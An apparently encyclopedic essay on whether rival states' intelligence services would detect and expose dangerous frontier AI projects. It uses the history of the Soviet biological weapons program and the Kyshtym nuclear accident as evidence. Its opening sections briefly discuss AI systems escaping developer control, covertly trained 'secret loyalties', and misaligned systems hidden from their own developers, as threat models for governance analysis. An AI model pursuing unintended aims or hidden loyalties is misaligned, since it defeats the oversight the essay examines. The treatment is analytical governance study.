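# Rival intelligence services as detectors and exposers of dangerous weapons programs and AI projects

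## The argument that rivals would expose a dangerous project

States run intelligence services partly to find out what weapons other states are secretly developing. Since the Second World War, these services have searched for nuclear, chemical and biological programs abroad using spies, satellites, intercepted messages and laboratory analysis. They found some programs early and others late, overlooked a few for years, and reported some that did not exist. Governments published some of what they learned and kept much of it secret.

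This history now bears on a debate about how many developers of *frontier* artificial intelligence (AI) the world should have. Frontier AI means systems at or beyond the most capable level yet reached, and a small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build it. Some researchers fear that such a system could escape its developers' control or give its owner overwhelming power. Some of these researchers would gather the work into one national or international project. Others would rather have several developers in several states, partly because they expect that if one state ran a dangerous project, a rival would find it and tell the world.

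That claim combines detection and exposure. *Detection* means that a state's intelligence service learns that a rival's secret program, site or accident exists, and roughly what it is. *Exposure* means that someone makes the finding public or gives it to an international body that can act on it. Detection often happens without exposure, since a state can stay silent about what it finds.

### The case for several developers

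In the strongest version of the argument, several states build frontier AI. Each has a motive to investigate the others' projects, because a rival's success could leave it at the rival's mercy and a rival's accident could cross borders. Each already has spies and satellites, and because it trains frontier systems itself, it employs people who can tell from a purchase order or a page of test results what a rival is doing. It also gains by publicizing what it finds, because the rival loses customers and allies and may have to slow down. A sole developer has no such rival watching it. The people who understand its work best are its own employees, and outsiders lack the skill to judge what they see.

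Published versions of this argument each cover part of it. The closest is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note on whether to merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It lists the loss of outsiders with the "technical expertise and incentives to expose malpractice" among the costs of a merger. For the same reason, it argues that a single project could probably install secret loyalties more easily, meaning that someone covertly trains a system to serve a faction, because fewer competent people would be there to notice. The note leans weakly against merging, mainly for fear of concentrated power, and stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

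Forethought had Western companies in mind, and states are very different. An engineer can move to another firm or talk to a newspaper, but an intelligence service has to protect its *sources and methods*, the people and techniques behind a piece of intelligence. If it publishes what it knows, it may expose them and so lose them.

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, makes a similar argument that relies on a different mechanism. He wants a network of laboratories in several democracies, so that if one of them creates a rogue AI, the others will have systems at least as capable to counter it. This defense would be used after the failure, and it depends on the laboratories sharing their progress, which rivals do not do. The writer David Brin comes closer to the idea of rivals watching one another. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he proposes "reciprocal accountability"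 among diverse, competing minds, and suspects that the most troubling efforts may be the secret ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the fullest case about states' motives and means in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They point out that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI, since such spying is their job even when the stakes are low, and that most laboratories have remarkably lax security. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about an American project to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. It argues that China could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity, and so would probably notice that the United States was getting close.

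Hendrycks and Khoja defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a scheme under which a state sabotages any threatening project it detects. *The Manhattan Trap* warns of espionage and military intervention. Both works support the claim that rivals would detect a project, but they leave open whether rivals would expose it.

The argument also depends on whether a state must build frontier AI to detect a dangerous project. A state with good spies and satellites but no frontier AI of its own could still find a secret data center. Building such AI helps mostly with interpreting what is found, and if a state could hire or train enough experts without racing to build, the case for several developers would be much weaker. Competition may also produce the conduct that rivals are supposed to reveal, so adding rivals may create more dangerous projects as well as more states watching for them. Forethought concedes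 that developers in a race have reason to move fast and neglect safety, though it adds that competition can also lead them to scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research.

### Five steps

For a rival to work as a check, five things have to happen:

1. Its service collects evidence of the project.
2. Its analysts interpret the evidence correctly.
3. Its government decides to publish, or to inform an international body.
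4. Other governments, experts or the public believe it.
5. The project changes: its owners stop it, slow it down or make it safer.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. Analysts may have a photograph that shows the project and misread it. Ministers may know the truth but prefer to use it in private talks. The accused government may deny everything and carry on.

Because all the steps must succeed, their probabilities multiply. The following figures are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic. Say the chance of collecting the evidence is 0.6. Given the evidence, the chance of reading it correctly is 0.7; given a correct reading, the chance of publication is 0.5; given publication, the chance of being believed is 0.6. Then

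0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126,

or about one in eight, although no step in the example is worse than a coin toss. If half of the projects exposed in this way then change course, the whole sequence works about 6 times in 100. Better spying helps less than one might expect. With perfect collection and perfect analysis, and the other figures as before, the world would still learn of the project and believe it only 30 times in 100.

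A defender of plurality can answer that several rivals are watching, but their chances of success are hardly independent. A bunker that hides a project from one country's satellites will probably hide it from another's, allies pass the same reports to each other, and governments tend to share reasons for silence. If three states each had an independent chance of 0.126 of getting through the first four steps, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − (1 − 0.126)³, or about 0.33. If the three always succeeded or failed together, it would stay at 0.126, so the number of rivals matters less than how much they differ in what they can detect and in their reasons for staying silent.

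The calculation leaves out two ways in which surveillance could help without the full sequence being completed. A government may warn its rival privately and get it to change course without publicity. The risk of exposure may also be a deterrent. Odds of one in eight could deter leaders with a reputation to lose, though probably not leaders who think the race will decide everything. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a regime of threatened sabotage requires states to detect and respond faster than a rival can secretly advance past the permitted level. Publicity has to meet the same deadline, even though it acts more slowly than sabotage.

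### How services collect evidence

Arms control treaties use the phrase *national technical means* for a state's own satellites, sensors and interception systems, which it uses to monitor others without their cooperation. The American agreements with Moscow from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 expressly allowed this monitoring and forbade each side to interfere with it. States also use *human sources*, meaning spies and defectors, and analyze physical samples.

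The U.S. National Academies' 2005 assessment, *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, rates human sources the surest way to locate a secret store of bombs. Insiders have also exposed weapons programs. Participants in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb, gave Moscow its outline and many of its technical details, and Mordechai Vanunu, a nuclear technician, publicly described Israel's undeclared weapons work. But insiders can vouch only for what their jobs let them see, and an intelligence service cannot tell an honest account from an invented one if it has nothing else to compare it with.

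Intercepted communications can show who is dealing with whom, and sometimes that those people are hiding something. Intercepts show very little about an activity that involves few people and little communication. For this reason, the National Academies expected few useful intercepts from a small clandestine store.

Satellite images can reveal distinctive structures, such as the bunkers in which states normally keep nuclear weapons. They cannot show what is inside an ordinary building, and a building no bigger than a house could hold hundreds of warheads. Satellites may also miss smaller AI data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit for reliably spotting a data center from space at a power draw of about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of the H100 chips common in AI work.

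Inspectors can reconstruct what a facility has done by taking physical samples. In a reactor that uses graphite, neutrons change the impurities in the graphite. By measuring the proportions of different isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the same element) in those impurities, inspectors can estimate how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime. The National Academies reported errors as low as 2 percent. For the American reactors at Hanford, which made 76.4 tons, a 2 percent error is about 1.5 tons, enough for well over a hundred bombs. The method also cannot find a reactor that nobody knows about, because someone has to go there and drill. Radiation from stored material is little help in a search, because detectors pick it up only within about 100 meters and shielding hides it easily.

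Nuclear explosions are unusually easy for rivals to detect, because they send shock waves and particles far beyond the border. Training an AI system, however, puts nothing into the air that a foreign aircraft could collect. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that Washington could detect a covert Soviet detonation much more easily than it can gauge the state of a rival's AI technology.

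### Missed programs and false alarms

Outside intelligence services can make two kinds of error. A *missed program*, or false negative, is a real program that they failed to detect or badly underestimated. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a report of a program or violation that did not exist.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an AI example of each. American analysts could see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they could overlook a powerful new design for AI models, and China could reach superintelligence first. The essay also cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that needed far less money and infrastructure than its American counterparts. Senior US officials said they were surprised by it in January 2025. Counting chips and data centers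 would have been a poor way to predict it.

An intelligence service can miss fewer programs by raising the alarm on weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. Each false alarm makes the next warning harder to believe, even if it is true, and where states have threatened sabotage, a mistaken report could start a conflict.

### What two treaties require

A service that wants to expose a program needs somewhere to take its evidence, and the two treaties most relevant to the historical cases differ greatly in the options they offer.

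The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. That was not unusual. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only two major non-nuclear arms control agreements since the Second World War that require verification, and this convention is not one of them. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members hold a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the five, ran a large biological weapons program after joining the convention.

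The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members never to acquire nuclear weapons. Those members must declare their nuclear material and accept *safeguards*, the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody is using it for weapons. The system at first concentrated on declared sites, and Baker finds that it repeatedly failed to detect *undeclared facilities*, those that a state was obliged to report but did not. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, which shocked governments into strengthening the rules.

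Inspectors now have wider access in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, and Baker knows of no major failure under that stronger system. The record is encouraging but thin, because it contains at most a few known attempts at serious violation and would not include any that everyone missed. The IAEA still depends partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. Rival services are thus part of how the treaty works, since they can report a suspected site to the IAEA, which can then ask to see it.

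*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt the most dangerous frontier AI development. Until states adopt something like it, a government with evidence against a rival's project can publish that evidence or share it privately with allies, but it has no inspectorate to send.

### Three things a rival might look for

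"A dangerous AI project" covers three different targets, and the evidence for one may say nothing about the others.

A *hidden project* is the closest to the historical cases, because rivals must first find out that it exists. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, imagines a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, run by a state with excellent security and undeclared data centers. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because only its *compute* (the specialized chips and the data centers that house them) leaves a notable physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips.

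A project is *reckless* if it continues despite inadequate safety testing, security or control, whatever its developers intend. Even if everyone knows where the project is, satellites are nearly useless for detecting recklessness, because the evidence lies in test results, internal warnings and managers' decisions. An intelligence service needs an insider or access to the computers to obtain it. Harack, Trager and colleagues accept in *Verification for International AI Governance* that cyber operations can reveal a great deal, but doubt that they would give reliable and continuing access to everything a rival computes. The service may also struggle to convince others. A factory full of anthrax is hard to explain away, but a developer accused of testing too little can answer that it tested enough, and there is no agreed standard for settling the dispute.

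A *misaligned* system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Bengio compares it to a contractor who follows the letter of an agreement but defeats its purpose. The developers may not know that their system is misaligned, and then a rival could not find out by reading their stolen files, however complete, and would have to test the system. If the developer sells access or publishes the model, the rival can do that without spying, and its own experience of building such systems would be a real advantage. If the developer keeps the system in-house, the rival needs inside access or a stolen copy. AI Frontiers notes that spying to monitor a competitor is hard to separate from stealing the secrets needed to catch up, and a government that had obtained a copy would have good reason to keep quiet about what it found.

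## The Soviet biological weapons program, 1972–1992

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons program in history. American and British intelligence suspected parts of it from the 1950s, but did not learn how big it was until 1989, when a senior scientist defected. The two governments had ample motive and money to spy on Moscow, and the program violated a treaty they had negotiated with the Soviets. If rival intelligence services were good at exposing secret weapons work, they should have caught this program early.

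### What Moscow hid

Soviet military scientists had worked on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s they were making little progress. One reason was that Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics and imposed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko on Soviet biology. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits the program's revival largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee. He argued that the Soviet Union had to apply the new techniques of genetic engineering to weapons. Several scientists from the program thought he cared less about weapons than about influence and research money. He supposedly remarked that the party would not pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon.

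Accounts date the decision to expand the program to between 1969 and 1972. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In June 1975, three months after the treaty came into force, a Soviet representative told the Committee on Disarmament that his country had none of the agents or weapons the treaty banned.

The Politburo created Biopreparat as a nominally civilian organization for biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any of its sites. The armed forces kept their own institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and a test range on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. The agriculture ministry ran a separate program against crops and livestock.

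Estimates of the program's size differ, partly because people count different things. Davis gives Biopreparat 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees, with perhaps another 15,000 at the military institutes, but his 52 sites include workshops, garages and cover operations. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole program, just under 40 of them in Biopreparat. Smithson also puts the total staff at about 65,000, but estimates that only some 30,000 of Biopreparat's staff worked on weapons.

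Few of the program's staff knew what they were part of. Most recruits believed they had taken a job studying bacteria or viruses. Those with a higher clearance were told that their research would help defend the country against American germ weapons. Only those at the next level learned that the work was offensive, and even they rarely knew what the neighboring laboratory was doing. Someone who objected had no free press or independent legislator to go to, and only a handful of the most trusted scientists could travel abroad. Very few people therefore knew enough to be useful to a foreign intelligence service, and it could hardly ever meet them.

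### Photographs that settled nothing

The first good lead came from the Germans. During World War II, their intelligence officers had questioned Soviet prisoners about chemical and biological weapons. One of these officers, Walter Hirsch, compiled the results for the Americans. The Hirsch report of 1951 named Vozrozhdeniye Island as a test site.

*The Enigma of Soviet BW*, an article by Lexow and Hoptman in the CIA's internal journal, describes the search that followed. Analysts read everything they could find about the Aral Sea, including its fisheries and hydrochemistry, but learned almost nothing about the island. In 1957, high-altitude photographs revealed more than 150 buildings there, including barracks for about 1,400 people and a walled compound that looked like a laboratory. The photographs also showed five outlying sites, each with a tower.

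The island looked like a germ weapons range, but the analysts had three reasons for doubt. The grids for measuring how an agent spreads were small and did not resemble those at American proving grounds. The analysts saw no proper airstrip. People also appeared to live on a smaller island directly downwind, which seemed to rule out tests with live agents. New photographs in 1959 did not resolve these doubts. Lexow and Hoptman reported "no firm evidence" of an offensive program and added that an advanced one should have come to light by then, as the Soviet nuclear and chemical programs had.

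The suspicion was correct. Zilinskas writes that the range on the island opened in 1936, closed during the war and reopened in the 1950s as the country's only open-air site for testing germ weapons. In 1971, smallpox virus escaped from a test there and infected a scientist on a research ship, who carried it to the port of Aralsk, where people died. The CIA had photographed the island, but its analysts rejected the suspicion because they expected a Soviet range to look like an American one, with the same safety margins. They also took the lack of evidence as a sign that there was little to find, which is risky when a government is good at keeping secrets.

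Western interest in biological weapons declined after the United States gave up its own in 1969. According to Davis, governments reassigned or retired their experts and closed intelligence desks. In 1979 a senior British official still called the biological threat "nebulous."

In 1975, American satellite photographs suggested that the Soviet Union was expanding suspected germ weapons plants at Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Omutninsk when it should have been dismantling them. Beecher (1980) reported in the *Boston Globe* article *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* that officials thought the evidence inconclusive. They decided not to raise it with Moscow, partly to protect détente, the easing of tensions between the superpowers. Intelligence analysts later cleared Omutninsk, although Biopreparat did have a plant there.

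Better cameras would not have solved the problem, because bacteria for weapons grow in fermenters, like the microbes used to make many medicines, cheeses and beers. Smithson points out that a weapons plant has hardly any external features that give it away, and that even someone inside would struggle to tell it from a civilian plant. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) made a similar point about research, noting that doctors and weapons designers both want to know how virulent a microbe is, how many cells cause an infection and how it behaves in the air. Many Biopreparat factories made veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some of them for export. A photograph could show that a site was growing or that soldiers guarded it, but not what its owners intended, and intent mattered because the treaty allowed defensive research.

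Moscow could therefore admit that a site existed without revealing much. In October 1987 it sent the United Nations a list of its biological defense facilities. According to a State Department cable (1988), the list included Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk.

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 68 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals that was closed to foreigners. The outbreak turned a vague suspicion into a public accusation, but it took 15 years to settle what had happened.

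*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reproduces the American documents. In October 1979, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a serious germ accident. The CIA had a similar story from an émigré, who spoke of 40 to 60 deaths, but it considered the evidence insufficient. Analysts took a closer look at satellite images and intercepts from the previous spring only after more detailed reports arrived early in 1980. They found evidence that the United States had held for most of a year: roadblocks, decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defense minister. Beecher's officials said they had known of an incident soon after it happened, but they too credited émigrés with making the case strong enough to use.

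By March 1980, most American agencies agreed there was a "high probability" that the compound still housed an active program, according to the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The State Department dissented, accepting that the accident had involved weapons stocks but seeing too little evidence that the plant was still producing them.

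Washington protested to Moscow on March 17, while members of the convention were reviewing it in Geneva. A State Department spokesman also spoke publicly of "disturbing indications" of a violation, as Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reported. The Soviets replied three days after the protest, blaming an ordinary outbreak among livestock. According to their reply, the text of which is in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980), people had caught intestinal anthrax by eating meat that traders had sold without veterinary checks, and there had been no quarantine. American officials considered asking for an inspection by scientists from neutral countries, but some worried that the Soviets would clean out the plant first and make Washington look silly.

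The meat story was false but plausible. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, and veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime campaigner against biological weapons, to examine its evidence, and he was not persuaded. American analysts believed that inhaled anthrax killed within days, so they supposed that people kept dying for nearly two months because a second group had eaten meat from contaminated cattle. Meselson pointed out that none of the evidence showed intestinal anthrax. He also doubted the reliability of the sources, who were mostly repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had also helped discredit another American charge, that Soviet allies were attacking people in Southeast Asia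 with a toxin known as "yellow rain."

Soviet officials briefed Meselson in Moscow in 1986, and in 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their autopsy data in three American cities. He called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The CIA never accepted it, and in 1988 its analysts mocked the Soviet claim that so many men died because heads of households got the biggest portions of meat.

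Soviet journalists began to challenge the official story in 1990, but the decisive change came from Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President George Bush that the Americans had been right. In a May interview, he said the KGB, the Soviet security service, had admitted that "our military development was the cause."

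Meselson went to Sverdlovsk with a team that June, and again in August 1993. Russian doctors showed the team tissue they had kept from the victims' chests, which had damage typical of inhaled anthrax. The researchers interviewed survivors and families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther out along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat was unlikely to have produced this pattern. The team published the result in *Science* as *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994).

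Both sides had made mistakes. Rediscovered studies from the 1950s showed that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, so inhalation alone could explain the late deaths. Meselson had found a real flaw in the American account but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The Americans were right about the cause but had spoken of hundreds of deaths, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had said that a pressurized system probably exploded. People in the program later testified that maintenance workers had failed to replace a vent filter.

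Experts still disagreed about how much anthrax had escaped, which bears on whether the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. Meselson estimated the release at between a few milligrams and a gram of spores, an amount that could have come from legal defensive research. The Defense Intelligence Agency had put it at up to 10 kilograms, which would suggest production. William Patrick, a veteran of the American program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later confirmed that the compound had made anthrax on an industrial scale. Alibek and Meselson may both be right, since a large factory can have a small leak.

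The program continued after it was exposed. The Soviet Union stopped making anthrax at Sverdlovsk after the accident, but it built a replacement plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, that produced a strain three times as lethal.

### What the defectors revealed

Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and was one of the few people in the program who could travel. While visiting France in 1989, he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. Hoffman (2010) dates this to late October in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, but Zilinskas gives March. Pasechnik told the British about a huge organization with a civilian front, whose scientists were engineering new pathogens. Alibek defected in 1992. The subtitle of his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), calls the Soviet effort the largest covert biological weapons program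 in the world.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet of 1986 shows roughly what Washington was willing to claim before the defections. It stated that the Soviet Union was making biological weapons and had begun to use genetic engineering to improve them. It described production plants under the Ministry of Defense and expertise contributed by research institutes, but its account of the program's organization did not mention Biopreparat. American intelligence had thus detected an illegal program but missed its largest part. Wampler and Blanton conclude that Reagan-era accusations, which many people thought exaggerated, understated the problem. Even after the defections, the Americans did not grasp the full extent of Stepnogorsk until they visited it in 1995. They estimated that it could make 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

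Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent more than a decade interviewing former Soviet scientists for a history of the program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes their conclusion that intelligence on the program was "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only slightly better in the 1980s. However, they could assess only the reports that the agencies had declassified, and an unknown number remain secret.

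Inside knowledge was also limited because both defectors came from Biopreparat, and no one from the military side has ever given an honest public account. Later research has contradicted some claims that spread in the 1990s. Davis wrote that intercontinental missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985 and mentioned the SS-18 in that context, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that nobody ever completed or tested a biological weapon for that missile.

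### Quiet pressure on Gorbachev

Britain passed Pasechnik's information to the United States, and both governments kept it secret. Bush did not bring it up when he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest and made clear that they wanted to settle the matter privately.

The West kept quiet mainly to protect Gorbachev. The Berlin Wall had just fallen, Germany's future was undecided, and the West was negotiating deep cuts in nuclear and conventional forces with him while his power at home was slipping. A public scandal over germ weapons could have weakened him further and helped the generals who opposed him. Protecting a source can hardly explain the silence, since Moscow knew of Pasechnik's defection and was already preparing for questions.

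Internal documents that Hoffman obtained show how Soviet officials responded. In December 1989 they decided to keep blaming the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on natural causes. In January the foreign ministry suggested a modest exchange of information with the Americans. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had said, and the diplomats backed down. The day after the ambassadors' protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a selective and misleading memorandum on the program.

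Secretary of State James Baker raised the subject with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, during a sightseeing trip and gave him a paper on what the Americans knew. Shevardnadze said he would check, and in August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." After long negotiations, British and American experts secretly visited Biopreparat sites for the first time in January 1991. Their hosts continued to lie, and the experts left more suspicious than when they arrived.

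Britain and the United States had still gained access, which a decade of public accusations had not achieved. The Soviet leadership had already begun to dispose of its stocks and filling lines because it expected a coming chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors. But research continued, and other members of the convention, who might have added to the pressure, did not know what the two governments knew.

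More about the program became public after the Soviet Union collapsed. At the end of 1991, the United States gave Yeltsin's foreign minister a CIA summary of the program and pressed for disclosure. Yeltsin banned the program in April 1992 and publicly admitted that spring that it had continued. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a trilateral statement in which Russia acknowledged the violation and promised access to military as well as civilian sites.

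Visits to civilian sites continued until 1994 and confirmed what the defectors had said. The promised visits to the military institutes never took place. The agreement was reciprocal, and Russian negotiators used this to stall by demanding access to American military medical laboratories overseas and detailed rules before any military visit. The process had ended by 1996. Russian officials also went back on the admission. In 1998 a senior general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, told an interviewer that professionals laughed at the Sverdlovsk story, and that his own computer analysis pointed to sabotage intended to discredit the institute.

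According to Zilinskas, the military institutes were still closed to outsiders in 2016. Nobody outside Russia has established what happened to the seed cultures and war plans, or whom the weapons were for. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think Russia may have kept parts of an offensive program, but they concede that the situation could be better than people fear.

### A false alarm in Moscow

The Soviet Union was also watching the United States, and it came to believe in an American program that no longer existed. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks in front of reporters. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that the Americans were converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. For years afterward, KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the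 Americans were still working on biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the program had ended but did not tell everyone who needed to know.

American intelligence had encouraged the mistake. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes the role of Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans. From the mid-1960s, Polyakov and other channels fed Moscow misleading information about American biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they claimed that a secret offensive program continued. The operation ran until mid-1971, when the United States was already negotiating a treaty to ban biological weapons. It ended after an official at an FBI briefing saw the danger and alerted the National Security Council.

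In the 1960s the FBI and the Army also passed the Soviets false information about nerve gas research. They did this through Joseph Cassidy, an Army sergeant whom the FBI had placed in the path of a Soviet naval attaché in 1959. The attaché recruited Cassidy, who spent two decades as a double agent. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* reprints an account of a conference at which Garthoff said that the false information may have spurred the Soviets to make deadlier chemical and biological agents.

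The biological deception probably strengthened Moscow's existing belief that the American weapons program continued, and made it harder for anyone there to argue that it had stopped. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake," and *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes their view that the false belief "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax production. The timing fits their view, since the false reports arrived while Moscow was deciding on its new program. But the available Politburo papers do not mention the reports, and none of the former Soviet scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had heard of them. Soviet leaders also had older grounds for suspicion. A secret 1967 decree had called for a response to the American program, which was real at the time, and Ovchinnikov had his own reasons to invoke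 the threat.

### Sixteen years to detection

Some parts of the program took much longer to discover than others. Satellites picked up signs of expansion at military plants in 1975, three years after Moscow signed the treaty, and Washington accused Moscow over the Sverdlovsk deaths in 1980, less than a year after they occurred. Biopreparat, founded in 1973, went undetected until Pasechnik defected in 1989. Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992, and Pasechnik's story reached the newspapers only in 1994 (Zilinskas, 2006, *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*).

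Nineteen years passed between Biopreparat's founding and Yeltsin's admission. For about the first sixteen, no Western government understood what Biopreparat was. Most of the remaining delay was due to London and Washington, which kept quiet about the program though they could have exposed it at any time.

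## Two Soviet nuclear accidents: Kyshtym and Chernobyl

Carelessness at a weapons plant may not break any treaty, so a foreign government that learns of it may have no violation to denounce. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant. American intelligence began hearing about it within eight months, but the U.S. government published nothing for almost twenty years. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, American intelligence noticed nothing at first, yet the Soviet government admitted the accident in less than three days.

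### The waste tank at Mayak

Mayak, a secret complex in the southern Urals, made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. Its closed city appeared on no map, so the accident there took the name of a nearby town, Kyshtym. Extracting plutonium leaves a highly radioactive liquid that heats itself as it decays. According to Johnston's *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste accident, 1957*, the plant kept this waste in underground steel tanks of about 300 cubic meters, each cooled by a heat exchanger.

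The cooling failed on one tank, and nobody repaired it. The liquid evaporated and left behind nitrates and acetates, which grew hot enough to explode on September 29, 1957. The blast had a force of at least 70 tons of TNT and blew off a 160-ton concrete lid. The explosion was chemical, not nuclear, but it released about 20 million curies of radioactivity (one curie is roughly the radioactivity of a gram of radium). About nine-tenths settled near the tank. The rest drifted about 300 to 350 kilometers northeast and came down inside the Soviet Union.

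About 270,000 people lived in the contaminated area, according to Thomas Rabl's 2012 essay for the Environment & Society Portal. The authorities moved 10,000 to 12,000 people and demolished more than 20 villages. About 1,100 people from the worst-hit villages were moved within 17 days, but most of the others waited at least eight months, and some nearly two years. Nobody told the villagers why they had to leave, and the regional press explained the strange colors in the sky as northern lights.

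### What the CIA heard

On April 13, 1958, before the CIA's first known report, the Danish newspaper *Berlingske Tidende* cited diplomatic channels from Moscow in reporting a "catastrophic accident," which it linked to Soviet weapons tests. Soran and Stillman (1982), in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, found a similar story about a Soviet atomic plant in a 1959 Austrian newspaper.

The CIA's earliest released report is dated May 23, 1958. Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair had independently said that everyone at home knew of an accidental atomic explosion that spring. They placed it in Chelyabinsk province, where Mayak is, and usually said that several score people had died. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* reproduces this report and later ones.

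In March 1959, an informant described an accident in the winter of 1957 at a plant in Kasli, close to Kyshtym. The informant said that shops in a nearby city had closed because people feared the milk and meat were contaminated, and that a few leading citizens had angered their neighbors by wearing personal radiation counters. A report that August said the authorities were resettling people because the soil was contaminated. The most detailed account dates from February 1961. Its source had heard that radioactive waste from a plant near Kyshtym had contaminated large areas, and that officials had burned down villages and let the inhabitants take only the clothes they wore. The source also knew of an explosion that had wrecked part of the plant, but dated it to March 1958 and could not tell whether it was nuclear or chemical.

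By early 1961, the CIA had reports that were right about the place, the contamination and the evacuations, but wrong about the date and vague about the cause. Two more reports, in December 1961, described a huge explosion in 1960 or 1961 and a red dust that made leaves curl up and fall. These may refer to another accident or be garbled accounts of the first. All of these are raw reports from informants. The CIA withheld 15 other documents, including a 1961 paper from its Office of Scientific Intelligence, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this its analysts believed.

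### Medvedev's detective work

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in London, made the accident widely known almost by chance. In a November 1976 article about dissident scientists for the British magazine *New Scientist*, he mentioned an explosion of buried nuclear waste in the Urals that had killed hundreds of people. He didn't know that this was news to Western experts. Sir John Hill, chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "a figment of the imagination," as Patterson (1979) recounts in a review of the book Medvedev then wrote to vindicate himself.

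Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel, soon backed Medvedev's account as a witness. He wrote to the *Jerusalem Post* that he had driven through the area in 1960. A sign had told drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometers, and only the chimneys were left of the houses along the road.

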